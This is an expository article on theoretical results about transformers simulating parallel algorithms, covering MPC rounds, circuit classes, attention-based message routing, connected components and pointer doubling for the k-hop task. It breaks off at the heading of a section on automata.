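# Transformers as simulators of parallel algorithms: what can be proved, what training finds, and what the proofs show

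## What it means for a transformer to execute a parallel algorithm

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) as a sequence of vectors and updates all the vectors at once, layer by layer. Nearly every large language model is a transformer. Theoretical computer scientists also study transformers as a model of computation, like Turing machines and circuits, and ask which algorithms a transformer can carry out and how large it must be to do so. Parallel algorithms are the obvious candidates because a transformer has no loop that processes its input one symbol at a time. Unless it writes out intermediate steps, it must process even a text of ten thousand tokens in only as many steps as it has layers.

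The main results are simulation theorems. A simulation theorem is a proof that for every algorithm in some class, there are network weights that reproduce the algorithm's output on every input of a given length. The value of such a proof depends on the class of algorithms, what counts as a transformer, and the order of "for every" and "there are".

### Work, depth and rounds

*Parallel*, a set of University of Utah lecture notes, gives the example of adding 7, 4, 2, 5, 1, 4, 9 and 2. One person has to do seven additions one after another. Four people can add neighbouring pairs at the same time to get 11, 7, 5 and 11. Two of them then add these in pairs to get 18 and 16, and one adds those to get 34. This still takes seven additions, but only three stages. Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, call the total number of operations the work, and the length of the longest chain of dependent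 operations the depth. Adding a million numbers this way takes 999,999 additions but only 20 stages.

More processors do not always help this much. Mergesort sorts the two halves of a list at the same time and then merges them. If a single processor merges them element by element, the last merge alone takes about n steps, however many other processors are available. Reducing the depth to about log n requires a better merging algorithm.

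The textbook model for such algorithms is the parallel random-access machine, or PRAM. Its processors share one memory, and in each time step every processor can read a word, write a word or perform one operation. (Variants differ in whether several processors may read or write the same word in the same step.) By Brent's theorem, a PRAM with P processors can run a circuit of two-input operations with work W and depth D in O(W/P + D) steps. With two processors, the four pairs above take two steps and each of the two later stages takes one, for a total of four. The PRAM is controversial, as Blelloch and Maggs admit, because no real machine gives every processor instant access to every word.

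Massively Parallel Computation (MPC) is a model of computer clusters that theorists developed to study systems such as MapReduce. An MPC algorithm runs for R rounds on q machines, each with s words of local memory. A word is about log n bits, enough to name one position in an input of length n. In each round, a machine can compute any function of its own memory, send at most s words to other machines, and receive at most s words. The model does not count the computation this function takes. Which machines it sends to may depend on the data. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) uses a version in which s grows like $n^{\delta}$ for some δ between 0 and 1, so no machine can hold the whole input.

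With s = 1,000, adding a million numbers takes two rounds, compared with 20 stages for the tree of pairs. A thousand machines each add up their own thousand numbers and send the totals to one machine, which adds those in the second round. In general the number of rounds is about log n / log s, which is the constant 1/δ. Hsu, Sanford and Telgarsky, in their slides for *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, list sorting and running totals as further constant-round problems. Finding the connected components of a sparse graph is harder. The known methods take a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the graph's diameter, and the slides leave open whether fewer than about log n rounds can be enough in general.

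### Circuits and small memories

Complexity theory has another set of yardsticks. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates may have any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. For NC1 the gates have at most two inputs and the depth may grow like log n. L, or logarithmic space, is the class of problems that an ordinary sequential computer can solve with O(log n) bits of working memory besides the input, which is room for a few pointers into the input and not much else. P is the class of problems that such a computer can solve in polynomial time. Provided that a simple program can generate the circuits, the classes nest:

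$$\text{TC0} \subseteq \text{NC1} \subseteq \text{L} \subseteq \text{P}$$

Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) still lists even the question of whether TC0 equals P as open. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues) gives several typical problems in these classes. Sorting and integer multiplication are in TC0. Evaluating a Boolean formula and composing a long list of permutations of five objects are among the hardest problems in NC1. Deciding whether an undirected graph is connected is among the hardest in L.

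*Shuffles and Circuits* (Roughgarden, Vassilvitskii and Wang, 2017) relates rounds to NC1 with a short argument. In a circuit of two-input gates, a gate in layer log s depends on at most s inputs, so a machine with room for s bits can compute log s layers in a single round. A circuit of depth log n therefore takes about log n / log s rounds, which is again constant when s is $n^{\delta}$. *On the Computational Complexity of MapReduce* (Fish, Kun and colleagues, 2015) shows that every problem solvable in less than logarithmic space also takes a constant number of rounds. The constant-round methods do not seem to extend to L itself, since L contains connectivity.

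The two scales do not correspond exactly, because the number of MPC rounds measures communication and leaves out local computation. A machine may compute any function of its memory within a round, so one round is enough to compute some functions that no polynomial-size circuit can.

### One transformer layer

Let the input have n tokens, and let $x_i$ be the vector of m numbers that the network currently keeps for token i. Before the first layer, $x_i$ encodes which symbol the token is and where it stands. A layer with one attention head then computes, in the notation of Kolaitis and Sengupta slightly simplified:

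$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = x_i + W_O\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

$$x_i' = y_i + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 y_i + b_1) + b_2$$

The first line gives each token a query, a key and a value. In the second line, the score of token j for token i is the inner product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the query's length d. The softmax function turns the n scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and token i receives the weighted average of all the values. The third line applies a small multilayer perceptron to each token separately, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer usually has several heads, whose outputs are added together. Models that generate text also have a mask, which restricts the sums to positions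 j ≤ i.

Proofs rely mostly on two special cases of attention. If one of eight keys matches the query with a score of 10 and the other seven score 0, the matching token gets 99.97 per cent of the weight, and attention in effect looks up a single value. If all eight scores are equal, every weight is 1/8. When the values are 7, 4, 2, 5, 1, 4, 9 and 2, each token then receives their mean, 4.25, and the perceptron multiplies this by 8 to get their sum, 34.

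So a single layer does what the tree of pairs did in three stages. It can do this because the attention sum runs over all n positions, much like a gate with unlimited inputs. For the same reason, TC0, with its majority gates, is the natural circuit class to compare with a transformer of constant depth. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for composing permutations, where the order of the factors matters.

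The likeness to a cluster is now easy to spell out.

| In MPC | In a transformer |
|---|---|
| machine | token position |
| local memory (s words) | width (m numbers per token) |
| local computation | queries, keys, values and the perceptron, token by token |
| exchange of messages | attention |
| round | layer |

Attention only partly matches communication in MPC. In MPC, the sending machine determines where a message goes, and the message arrives intact. In attention, the weight between two tokens depends on the receiver's query as well as the sender's key, and the receiver gets an average that mixes several messages. Recovering the separate messages from that average is the hard part of the proof by Sanford and colleagues, which turns R rounds into R + 1 layers. This kind of simulation saves depth but not total work, because every layer computes scores for all n² pairs of tokens, however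 few messages the algorithm has to send.

### The form of a simulation theorem

Stripped of its parameters, the theorem for MPC protocols reads as follows. For every protocol π and every input length n there exists a transformer $T_n$ such that, for every input x of length n, the transformer's output equals the protocol's:

$$\forall \pi \;\; \forall n \;\; \exists T_n \;\; \forall x \text{ of length } n: \quad T_n(x) = \pi(x)$$

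Because "there exists" comes before "for every input", the same set of weights has to work for all inputs of length n. If each input could have its own weights, the statement would be trivial, because for any single input there is a network that ignores it and always outputs the right answer. The theorem covers every input of length n, while a test set covers only a sample, so in this respect the theorem is stronger than any measured accuracy. It is weaker than it may seem in three other respects.

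$T_n$ may change with n. The network that added eight numbers had the factor 8 in its weights, and for nine numbers it would need a 9. That is harmless, but the same freedom lets a family of networks solve problems that no algorithm can. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) recalls the standard example for circuits, a family that accepts a string of n ones exactly when the n-th Turing machine halts. The correct answer for each n is a single bit, so a family with one circuit or one transformer per length can have the right bits built in. The usual remedy is to require uniformity, meaning that one simple program can generate the whole family. In an L-uniform family, a machine with logarithmic memory writes out $T_n$ when given n. In a fully uniform family, a single set of weights handles every length, which is closest to how people use a language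 model. Constructions often fall short of full uniformity. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), for example, has a simulation of ordinary computers whose width grows slowly with the input, and presents it as a stepping stone to models that need no new parameters for longer inputs.

Expressivity concerns which functions some setting of an architecture's weights can compute, while learnability concerns whether a training procedure can find such weights with a feasible amount of data and computation. A simulation theorem establishes only expressivity, because the prover chooses the weights by hand. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) describes much of this literature as "largely detached from learnability". The paper tries to connect the two for programs in C-RASP, a small language of counting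 and comparing that compiles into transformers. It bounds the number of training examples needed by roughly the depth times the width of the network. But the learner in the theorem draws random weights until one set fits all the examples, which could require a number of draws exponential in that product, so the theorem does not show that the computation is feasible.

If no weights compute a function, training cannot find any, so impossibility proofs also apply to trained networks, as far as the proofs' assumptions hold for those networks. However, a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them.

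The bounds also omit constant factors, which can be large. Sanford and colleagues give each token about $24\,s^4 \ln n$ slots for outgoing messages to keep the messages apart. With $n = 10^6$ tokens and $s = 10$ words of memory per machine, each token needs 3.3 million slots, more than three times the length of the whole input. A better proof may well need fewer. Still, a width that grows much more slowly than $n$ can far exceed $n$ at every input length used in practice.

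### Choices behind every theorem

Two theorems about transformers can seem to contradict each other and both be correct. Strobl and colleagues give the example of parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Hahn proved in 2020 that softmax transformers cannot decide parity, but in 2022 Chiang and Cholak built two that do. Hahn assumed that small changes in a token's vector cause only proportionally small changes in what the network computes from it, and required the network's probabilities to come arbitrarily close to the correct ones on long inputs. Each of Chiang and Cholak's constructions breaks one of these conditions. Readers of a simulation theorem should therefore check a handful of choices behind it.

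What a transformer can compute depends on its numerical precision, which is the easiest assumption to overlook. With exact rational numbers, a single number can store a text of any length in its digits. With a constant number of bits, as in real hardware, the weight 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough, and the averaging trick from the eight-number example fails. Most papers assume about log n bits per number.

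Softmax attention gives every token at least a little weight, which complicates proofs, so many theorists replace it with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score. When positions tie, average-hard attention splits the weight equally among them, and unique-hard attention picks one. Sanford and colleagues show that with log n bits of precision, a modified softmax head can give exactly the same result as hard attention if the highest score always leads by a margin that is not too small.

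The interesting widths are large enough for a token to encode its own position but well below n. Encoding a position takes about log n bits, so width times precision must be at least that large. Once the width reaches n, a single token can hold the entire input, and a theorem that also allows arbitrary functions on each token becomes trivial.

The theorist also chooses which functions a transformer can apply to each token. Sanford and colleagues allow the queries, keys, values and final perceptron to be any functions, even different ones at different positions. This isolates communication, which they want to study, but it also means that a function only an astronomically large perceptron could compute counts as no harder than an addition. Theorems showing that a transformer can do a task are harder to prove, but stronger, if they use real ReLU perceptrons of modest size. Impossibility results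 are stronger if local power is unlimited, because a task that such a network cannot do is also impossible for a realistic one. Roughgarden and colleagues point out that computer science has long used realistic models for designing algorithms and overpowered ones for proving limits.

The last of these choices is uniformity. Svete and colleagues found that, for transformers with blank tokens added to the input, precision and depth change what the network can compute, while the type of attention has little effect.

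The earliest results made the most generous assumptions. In 1995 Siegelmann and Sontag showed that recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, can simulate any Turing machine if their numbers may have unlimited digits. Pérez and colleagues proved the counterpart for transformers in 2021, with arbitrary precision and no limit on the number of tokens the network may write before it answers. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave a simpler proof, in which the transformer imitates a recurrent network, so the 1995 result applies. Universality therefore doesn't distinguish transformers from recurrent networks, and allowing unlimited digits or steps leaves no basis for comparing their efficiency. Pérez and colleagues did bound the resources their construction needs, which are about T written tokens and numbers of about log T bits to simulate T steps of a Turing machine. But the construction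 still works sequentially, writing one token per step, so it leaves open whether a transformer can do any of those steps at the same time.

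## Turning communication rounds into attention layers

To show that a transformer can do many steps of an algorithm at the same time, one needs a construction that spreads the work over all the tokens. Theorem 3.1 of Sanford and colleagues provides one for MPC protocols. Take a deterministic protocol π that runs for R rounds on inputs of n words. Its machines have $s = O(n^{\delta})$ words of local memory each and $n^{1+\gamma}$ words in total, with $0 < \gamma < \delta < 1$. Then some transformer with

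$$L = R+1 \text{ layers}, \qquad H = O(\log\log n) \text{ heads per layer}, \qquad m = O(n^{4\delta}\log n)$$

produces the same output as π on every input of n words.

The condition γ < δ keeps the number of machines, about $n^{1+\gamma-\delta}$, below n once n is large, so every machine can have its own token. For protocols with more machines, a general version of the theorem appends blank tokens to the input until every machine has one. Numbers have O(log n) bits, and the functions applied to each token may be arbitrary.

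### One layer per round

Token i simulates machine i. Because local functions are arbitrary, a machine's computation fits into the query, key and value functions of the same layer that delivers its messages. Local computation therefore adds no depth, and attention only has to move words between tokens.

The first layer collects the input, because a transformer receives one word per token, whereas the first n/s machines should start with s words each. The next R − 1 layers deliver the messages between consecutive rounds, and the last layer spreads the output back over the tokens, for a total of R + 1 layers.

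Collecting the input is easy. With s = 4, machine 1 needs words 1 to 4. Token 1 puts its word in the first of four places in its value vector, token 2 puts its word in the second, and so on, with zeros everywhere else. The average of the four vectors is a quarter of (w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄), so the words stay separate. This works because each word's destination and place do not depend on the input. In later rounds the destinations may depend on the data, so the proof cannot reserve places in advance.

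The routing lemma applies to those rounds. If each of n tokens sends at most s messages and receives at most s, and each message is at most β words long, then one layer with a single attention head of width $O(s^4 \beta \log n)$ can deliver all the messages at once.

### Selecting the senders

For each receiver, the head has to put equal weight on every token that has a message for it and no weight on the others. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) had already studied the reverse of this task, sparse averaging, in which each token lists q positions in the input and must output the average of the data at those positions. They proved that one attention head can do this if its width is about q, up to factors that depend on n and the precision, and that a much smaller width is not enough. In MPC the sender has the list instead of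 the receiver, but the same geometry solves both versions.

Give every token i a name vector $u_i$ whose entries are all $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, with signs chosen at random. Each name has length 1, and two different names are nearly orthogonal. To address a message to token 5 alone, a sender can use $u_5$ as its key. Token 5's query, which is its own name, then scores 1 against this key, and every other token's query scores close to 0. To address several tokens, the sender could try the sum of their names. This is nearly right, but the small overlaps between names add up. The proof corrects for them and obtains, for every set S of at most s tokens, an address vector $w_S$ such that

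$$u_i \cdot w_S = 1 \;\text{ for } i \in S, \qquad u_i \cdot w_S \le \tfrac{1}{2} \;\text{ for } i \notin S.$$

Names of length about s log n are enough, because of a lemma about random sign vectors that *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) restates. In that many dimensions, every combination of up to s of the vectors has nearly the length it would have if they were exactly orthogonal.

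A receiver with no messages attends to a dummy token, which scores 3/4 against every query and has a value of zero. The right tokens therefore always score at least 1/4 higher than the others, and multiplying all scores by a large constant turns softmax into hard attention. With a factor of 100 and a million tokens, the tokens that a receiver should ignore get at most about 0.0014 per cent of the weight in total. A somewhat larger factor pushes this below the rounding error, so the average over the senders becomes exact.

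So far the head needs a width of only about s log n. Nearly all the width the lemma requires is for the values, which must still be recoverable after the head averages them.

### Why averaging loses messages, and how copies save them

Suppose machine 1 sends the number 3 to machine 2, and machine 3 sends it the number 5. If the value vectors contain only these numbers, machine 2 receives their average, 4. It would also receive 4 if the numbers 2 and 6 were sent, so it can't recover the original numbers from the average. Giving each possible sender a separate place in the vector would solve this, but it would take n places because any of the n machines might be a sender.

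Another complication is that a token has only one value vector per head, so every receiver that attends to the token gets all of it. If machine 1 also sends a 7 to machine 4, some of that 7 ends up at machine 2.

The solution is to send several copies of each message. Each value vector has a fixed number of slots, and the sender writes the message into several of them as a packet containing the message, the sender's number, the receiver's number and a 1 that marks the slot as occupied. A fixed table of zeros and ones, which works like a hash function, determines the slots from the sender and receiver alone. All other slots contain zeros. If two of a sender's packets would fall into the same slot, the sender leaves that slot blank.

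In the example, the table assigns slots 1 and 3 to messages from machine 1 to machine 2, slots 2 and 3 to messages from machine 3 to machine 2, and slot 4 to messages from machine 1 to machine 4.

| Slot | Machine 1 writes | Machine 3 writes | Twice the average | What machine 2 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2, 1) | blank | (3, 1, 2, 1) | reads 3 from machine 1 |
| 2 | blank | (5, 3, 2, 1) | (5, 3, 2, 1) | reads 5 from machine 3 |
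| 3 | (3, 1, 2, 1) | (5, 3, 2, 1) | (8, 4, 4, 2) | ignores it: two packets collided |
| 4 | (7, 1, 4, 1) | blank | (7, 1, 4, 1) | ignores it: meant for machine 4 |
| 5 | blank | blank | (0, 0, 0, 0) | ignores it: empty |

Machine 2 is not given the number of senders in the average, but it can compute it from the last entries, which are ½, ½, 1, ½ and 0. The smallest nonzero entry belongs to a slot with a single packet, so it equals 1 divided by the number of senders. Here it is ½, so machine 2 doubles every entry, then keeps the packets that end in 1 and carry its own number.

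Both messages collided in slot 3, but each had a second copy elsewhere. Decoding fails only if every copy of some message collides with another packet. The proof therefore needs a table that leaves every message at least one copy without a collision, whatever the protocol sends.

### Where the fourth power comes from

A receiver may have s senders, each of which may have sent s messages, most of them to other machines. So up to $b = s^2$ packets can collide in the average the receiver gets.

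The table has one row for each of the n² pairs of sender and receiver, and one column for each slot. It has to satisfy the following condition. For any b rows, and for each row among them, some column has a 1 in that row and a 0 in the other rows. Fill in the table at random, with a 1 in each cell with probability 1/(b+1). The chance that a given column isolates a given row is then

$$\frac{1}{b+1}\left(1-\frac{1}{b+1}\right)^{b} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{e(b+1)},$$

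and the chance that none of d columns does so is at most $\exp(-d/(e(b+1)))$. There are at most about $(n^2)^{b+1}$ ways to choose the set of rows and the row to isolate. If

$$(n^2)^{b+1}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{e(b+1)}\right) < 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d > 2e\,(b+1)^2\ln n,$$

a random table has some chance of satisfying the condition everywhere, so at least one such table exists.

The factor b + 1 enters twice, once because a column rarely isolates a given row and once because the table has to work for about $n^{2b}$ different sets of rows at once. With b = s², this gives s⁴ log n slots, and a more generous estimate gives the 24 s⁴ ln n mentioned earlier.

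Each slot holds β + 3 numbers. A machine might send a single message of s words or s messages of one word, and one head that handles both needs a width of about s⁵ log n. Sanford and colleagues reduce this by a factor of s by using different heads for different message lengths. A machine limited to s words in total can send at most s/β messages of β words, so longer messages need fewer slots. One head handles messages of one word, the next those of 2 to 15 words, and a third those of 16 to 8,191 words. Apart from a common factor of log n and a constant, their widths are 2s⁴, s⁴ and s⁴/8. The upper limits grow so fast that O(log log n) heads are enough for any message length, and the total width stays at O(s⁴ log n). Since s is $O(n^{\delta})$, the total width matches the theorem's $n^{4\delta}\log n$.

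### What the width amounts to

The table below gives the bound for n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms. The last column shows how many rounds a protocol with that much memory takes to add a million numbers.

| δ | Words per machine (s) | Width ($n^{4\delta}\log n$) | Rounds to add the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 4 | about 5,000 | 10 |
| 0.15 | about 8 | about 79,000 | 7 |
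| 0.20 | about 16 | about 1,260,000 | 5 |

In the last row the width is larger than the input, which makes the theorem's bound of R + 1 layers trivial. When local functions are arbitrary, a transformer of width n can compute anything in one layer, no matter how many rounds the protocol takes. Token j writes its word into coordinate j of its value vector and leaves the rest at zero. With equal attention weights, every token receives 1/n times the complete input. The perceptron multiplies this by n and applies the function that the network is supposed to compute, however hard that function is.

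For very large n, the theorem is nontrivial as long as δ is below 1/4. At a million tokens, the factor log n lowers the limit on δ to just under 0.2, or about 15 words per machine. With the constants included, even s = 4 and single-word messages require about 340,000 numbers per token.

A general simulation can also be an inefficient way to solve a particular problem. With four words per machine, it uses 11 layers of width 5,000 or more to add a million numbers, while the averaging trick with equal weights needs only one layer. The theorem is most useful for problems that have a good MPC protocol and no obvious simpler solution using attention.

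### Connected components in log D layers

Finding connected components is such a problem. The input is a list of edges, and the output labels each vertex so that two vertices share a label exactly when a path connects them. Let D be the largest diameter of any component, where a component's diameter is the greatest distance between two of its vertices, counted in edges along a shortest path.

A simple method is to link every vertex to its neighbours' neighbours repeatedly. Each repetition roughly halves all distances, so after about log D repetitions (ten for D = 1,000) every vertex is directly linked to its whole component and can take the smallest vertex number in it as its label. But the number of links grows quickly, so the method needs a lot of memory. *Deterministic Massively Parallel Connectivity* (Coy and Czumaj, 2021) gives n³ words in total as an example of enough memory, and a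 transformer would then need about $n^{3-\delta}$ tokens to have one for each machine.

Andoni and colleagues found a more efficient algorithm in 2018, which alternates between adding links and merging vertices. If every vertex has at least b neighbours, some set of about (n log n)/b vertices includes a neighbour of every vertex outside it. Each vertex outside the set merges with a neighbour inside. Fewer vertices now share the same memory, so each can have more neighbours, and the next merger removes a larger fraction of the remaining vertices. Ignoring the log n factor, the number of neighbours that memory allows per vertex squares in each phase, for example from 16 to 256 to 65,536, so about log log n phases are enough. Each phase can take log D rounds, which gives a total of O(log D · log log n). Behnezhad and colleagues reduced this to O(log D + log log n). Both algorithms made random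 choices, but Coy and Czumaj found a deterministic version with the same bound as the second, and Theorem 3.1 covers deterministic protocols of this kind.

For any constant ε > 0, choosing δ slightly below ε/4 makes $n^{4\delta}\log n$ less than $n^{\varepsilon}$ for large n, so the protocol becomes a transformer of width $O(n^{\varepsilon})$ with O(log log n) heads. Sanford and colleagues give its depth as O(log D), without the term log log n. That term matters only if D is smaller than log n, which is about 20 for a million vertices, because otherwise log D is at least as large as log log n. The term is probably missing because Theorem 3.1 permits $n^{1+\gamma}$ words of total memory, while Coy and Czumaj's main theorem allows only as much as the input takes up. If each vertex can have $n^{\gamma}$ neighbours from the start, a constant number of phases is enough. *Optimal Deterministic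 Massively Parallel Connectivity on Forests* (Balliu, Latypov and Maus, 2022) gives a deterministic algorithm that takes O(log D) rounds on forests, which are graphs without cycles.

The O hides a dependence on ε. Narrower tokens correspond to machines with less memory, which need more rounds for basic steps such as sorting. The same method yields transformers of depth O(log D) that construct a rooted spanning forest, a set of edges that connects each component without cycles. MPC protocols can also simulate transformers, which is why a much smaller depth is believed not to be enough.

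### Relaying messages to save width

Theorem 3.1 gives no useful bound for protocols with more than $n^{1/4}$ words per machine, and the paper left open whether a better simulation could handle them. A few months later, *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) showed that one can. For any constant δ′ between δ and 1, a transformer can simulate the protocol with width $O(n^{\delta'})$, a single head per layer and depth O(R). When δ′ is close to δ, the width grows only slightly faster than the local memory, instead of with its fourth power.

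The fourth power came from the number of machines each machine might exchange messages with, not the amount of data. If each machine sends to and receives from at most k others, at most k² packets can collide, and about k⁴ log n slots are enough. Each slot must hold up to s words, so the width is about $k^4 s \log n$. With $k = n^{\rho}$ for a small ρ, this is $n^{\delta+4\rho}\log n$.

A machine may still have messages for s different destinations, so it sends them through intermediaries. With a million machines that have six-digit addresses, for example, a packet goes first to a machine whose address matches the destination's first digit, then to one that matches the first two digits, and arrives after six steps. No machine needs to contact more than a few others at a time. Many packets heading for the same region could overload a machine on the way, so before each step the machines count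 the packets in their neighbourhood and jointly assign each one a route, such that no machine holds more than about 2s words. The number of steps is proportional to (1+γ)/ρ, and so is the maximum number of rounds per step, so one round of the original protocol becomes $O((1+\gamma)^2/\rho^2)$ rounds.

This factor does not depend on n, so it is absorbed into the constant in O(R), but it is not small. For a protocol with $s = n^{0.2}$ and a target width of $n^{0.4}$, ρ has to be below 0.05, which means at least 400 layers for every original round, before counting other constants. At a million tokens the scheme breaks down, because each step divides a neighbourhood into about $n^{\rho/2}$ smaller ones, which is only 1.4 for ρ = 0.05. The improvement concerns how width grows for extremely long inputs and does not show how to build a network of realistic size.

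The result is still important in theory because some of the most general MPC protocols need more than $\sqrt{n}$ words per machine. Nanongkai and Scquizzato showed that protocols with slightly more memory than that can solve, in O(log n) rounds, every problem solvable by circuits of polynomial size and depth O(log² n). These problems include everything in L, as well as finding shortest paths and deciding whether one vertex can reach another along directed edges. The new simulation shows that transformers with O(log n) layers can solve all of them with width $n^{1/2+\varepsilon}$, whereas Theorem 3.1 would have given a width of n² log n, which is too large to be useful.

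Counting triangles can be done with even less depth. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues also convert an MPC algorithm for this problem into a transformer with O(log log n) layers. The transformer needs no blank tokens if the graph is sparse enough, for instance if every vertex has a bounded number of neighbours.

### Cheaper attention and real perceptrons

All these simulations compute a score for every pair of tokens. Sanford and colleagues suspected that their routing might depend on this and fail under a faster approximation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, avoid this problem with an attention mechanism in which a query attends only to keys close to it. Their simulation needs just the extreme case, in which a query attends only to keys identical to it. The network can then sort the keys and look up each query by binary search. For a million tokens, this takes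 on the order of 20 million vector comparisons, compared with a trillion scores for standard attention.

This requires more heads, because a key that has to match a query exactly can address only one receiver, whereas a softmax key can address s receivers at once through the vector $w_S$. A sender therefore needs a separate head for each of its messages. A receiver may still get several messages through the same head, averaged together, so the copies and slots remain necessary. Adding relays reduces the width here too.

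| Attention and delivery | Layers | Heads | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, direct | R + 1 | O(log log n) | $O(n^{4\delta}\log n)$ |
| Softmax, relayed | O(R) | 1 | $O(n^{\delta'})$ |
| Exact match, direct | R + 1 | $O(n^{\delta})$ | $O(n^{5\delta}\log n)$ |
| Exact match, relayed | O(R) | $O(n^{(\delta'-\delta)/4})$ | $O(n^{\delta'})$ |

The 2025 result shows that the messages can be delivered without quadratic work, but it does not improve on the width of the 2024 result.

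Other recent constructions use different machine models and count different resources. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) studies masked diffusion models, which start from blanked-out tokens and can fill in many of them in each pass. In its construction, a constant-depth transformer simulates T parallel steps of a PRAM in O(T) passes, so the parallel steps correspond to passes through the network rather than layers. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* simulates ordinary computers using a width of about log² n, but it works sequentially and writes out tokens for every step.

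None of the MPC simulations replaces the arbitrary local functions with ReLU perceptrons of bounded size. This is impossible for MPC in general, because the model puts no limit on local computation. But Liu and colleagues point out that many MPC algorithms use only simple local computations, which a small perceptron can imitate.

Even then, someone would have to work out how large a perceptron the delivery itself needs. To place its packets, a token needs the list of slots to use for each of the n possible receivers. For s = 4 and a million tokens, its part of the table has about 85 billion entries. A perceptron of reasonable size could not store them, so it would need a formula to compute them on demand. The random-table argument shows that suitable entries exist but does not supply such a formula.

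## Shortening a chain of steps by doubling

The general simulation uses most of its width to deliver whatever messages a protocol sends. Some tasks need much less width because each token only has to read from one or two others in each layer. Transformers can solve two such tasks in logarithmic depth, even though each step appears to need the result of the one before. The constructions are small enough to follow by hand.

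### The k-hop task

When a token has occurred earlier in a text, a language model can often predict the next token by looking up what followed it before. Researchers have found attention heads in trained models that do this, and call them induction heads. Sanford and colleagues introduced the k-hop task, which repeats this look-up k times, each time starting from the token that the previous look-up found. In their slides, they compare it to working out the profession of John's mother when one sentence says that she is Helen and another says that Helen is a doctor.

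For an input $x_1, \dots, x_n$, define the pointer of position i as

$$p(i) = \max\{\, j \le i : x_{j-1} = x_i \,\},$$

the latest position whose predecessor carries the same token as position i. If there is no such position, p(i) is 0 and the answer is a blank. Otherwise the one-hop answer is the token at p(i), the two-hop answer is the token at p(p(i)), and the k-hop answer is the token at $p^k(i)$, where $p^k$ means p applied k times.

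In the string d e c d b c a b a, position 9 holds an a. The only earlier a is at position 7, so p(9) = 8, and position 8 holds a b. The previous b is at position 5, so p(8) = 6, and position 6 holds a c. In the same way, p(6) = 4 and p(4) = 2. The one- to four-hop answers at position 9 are therefore b, c, d and e.

A transformer that followed the pointers one by one would need a layer for each hop.

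### Doubling the pointers

Every position has its own pointer, and a transformer can find them all at the same time. Now let every position look up the pointer stored at the place it points to. Position 9 points to 8, which points to 6, so position 9 learns that p²(9) = 6. Meanwhile position 6 learns that p²(6) = 2. One more look-up then takes position 9 to the end of the chain:

$$p^4(9) = p^2(p^2(9)) = p^2(6) = 2.$$

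Two compositions give four hops, and a third would give eight. This method, called pointer doubling, saves time because position 6 computes its two-hop pointer before it is known that position 9 will need it. Most of the other positions do work that the answer at position 9 doesn't use.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | e | c | d | b | c | a | b | a |
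| p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| p² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| p⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Theorem 4.2 of Sanford and colleagues turns this into a transformer. For every k, and every alphabet of at most n symbols, a causally masked transformer with

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2 \text{ layers}, \qquad H = 1 \text{ head per layer}, \qquad m = O(1)$$

outputs the k-hop answer at every position. For k = 4 it has four layers.

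| Layer | Token i attends to | Token i then stores | Stored at position 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | position i − 1 | the preceding token | b |
| 2 | the latest position whose preceding token is $x_i$ | p(i) and the token there | 8, b |
| 3 | p(i) | p²(i) and the token there | 6, c |
| 4 | p²(i) | p⁴(i) and the token there | 2, e |

Layer 2 searches by content. Each token's key is its predecessor, copied in layer 1, and the query compares this key with the current token. If several keys match, a small bonus for later positions selects the last one. The other layers look up a position that is already known, which takes only two coordinates if the n positions are spaced evenly around a unit circle. The inner product of two positions is then 1 if they are the same and less than 1 otherwise. With 1,000 positions, a neighbour scores only about 0.00002 less, so turning softmax into hard attention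 takes a larger scaling factor than in the routing lemma, but a million is enough. A token therefore carries only a few numbers, each of about log n bits, however long the input is.

The layer count needs a small correction when k is not a power of two. For k = 3 the formula gives three layers, but the recursion in the paper's proof then ends at p² instead of p³. A fourth layer fixes this by letting token i attend to p²(i) and read the one-hop pointer there. In general, ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2 layers are enough. Each token keeps its pointers for h and h + 1 hops, and one look-up turns these into the pointers for either 2h and 2h + 1 hops or 2h + 1 and 2h + 2. Rounding up also fits the networks that Sanford and colleagues trained, in which four layers handled up to 4 hops and five layers up to 8.

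### Automata and the parallel scan

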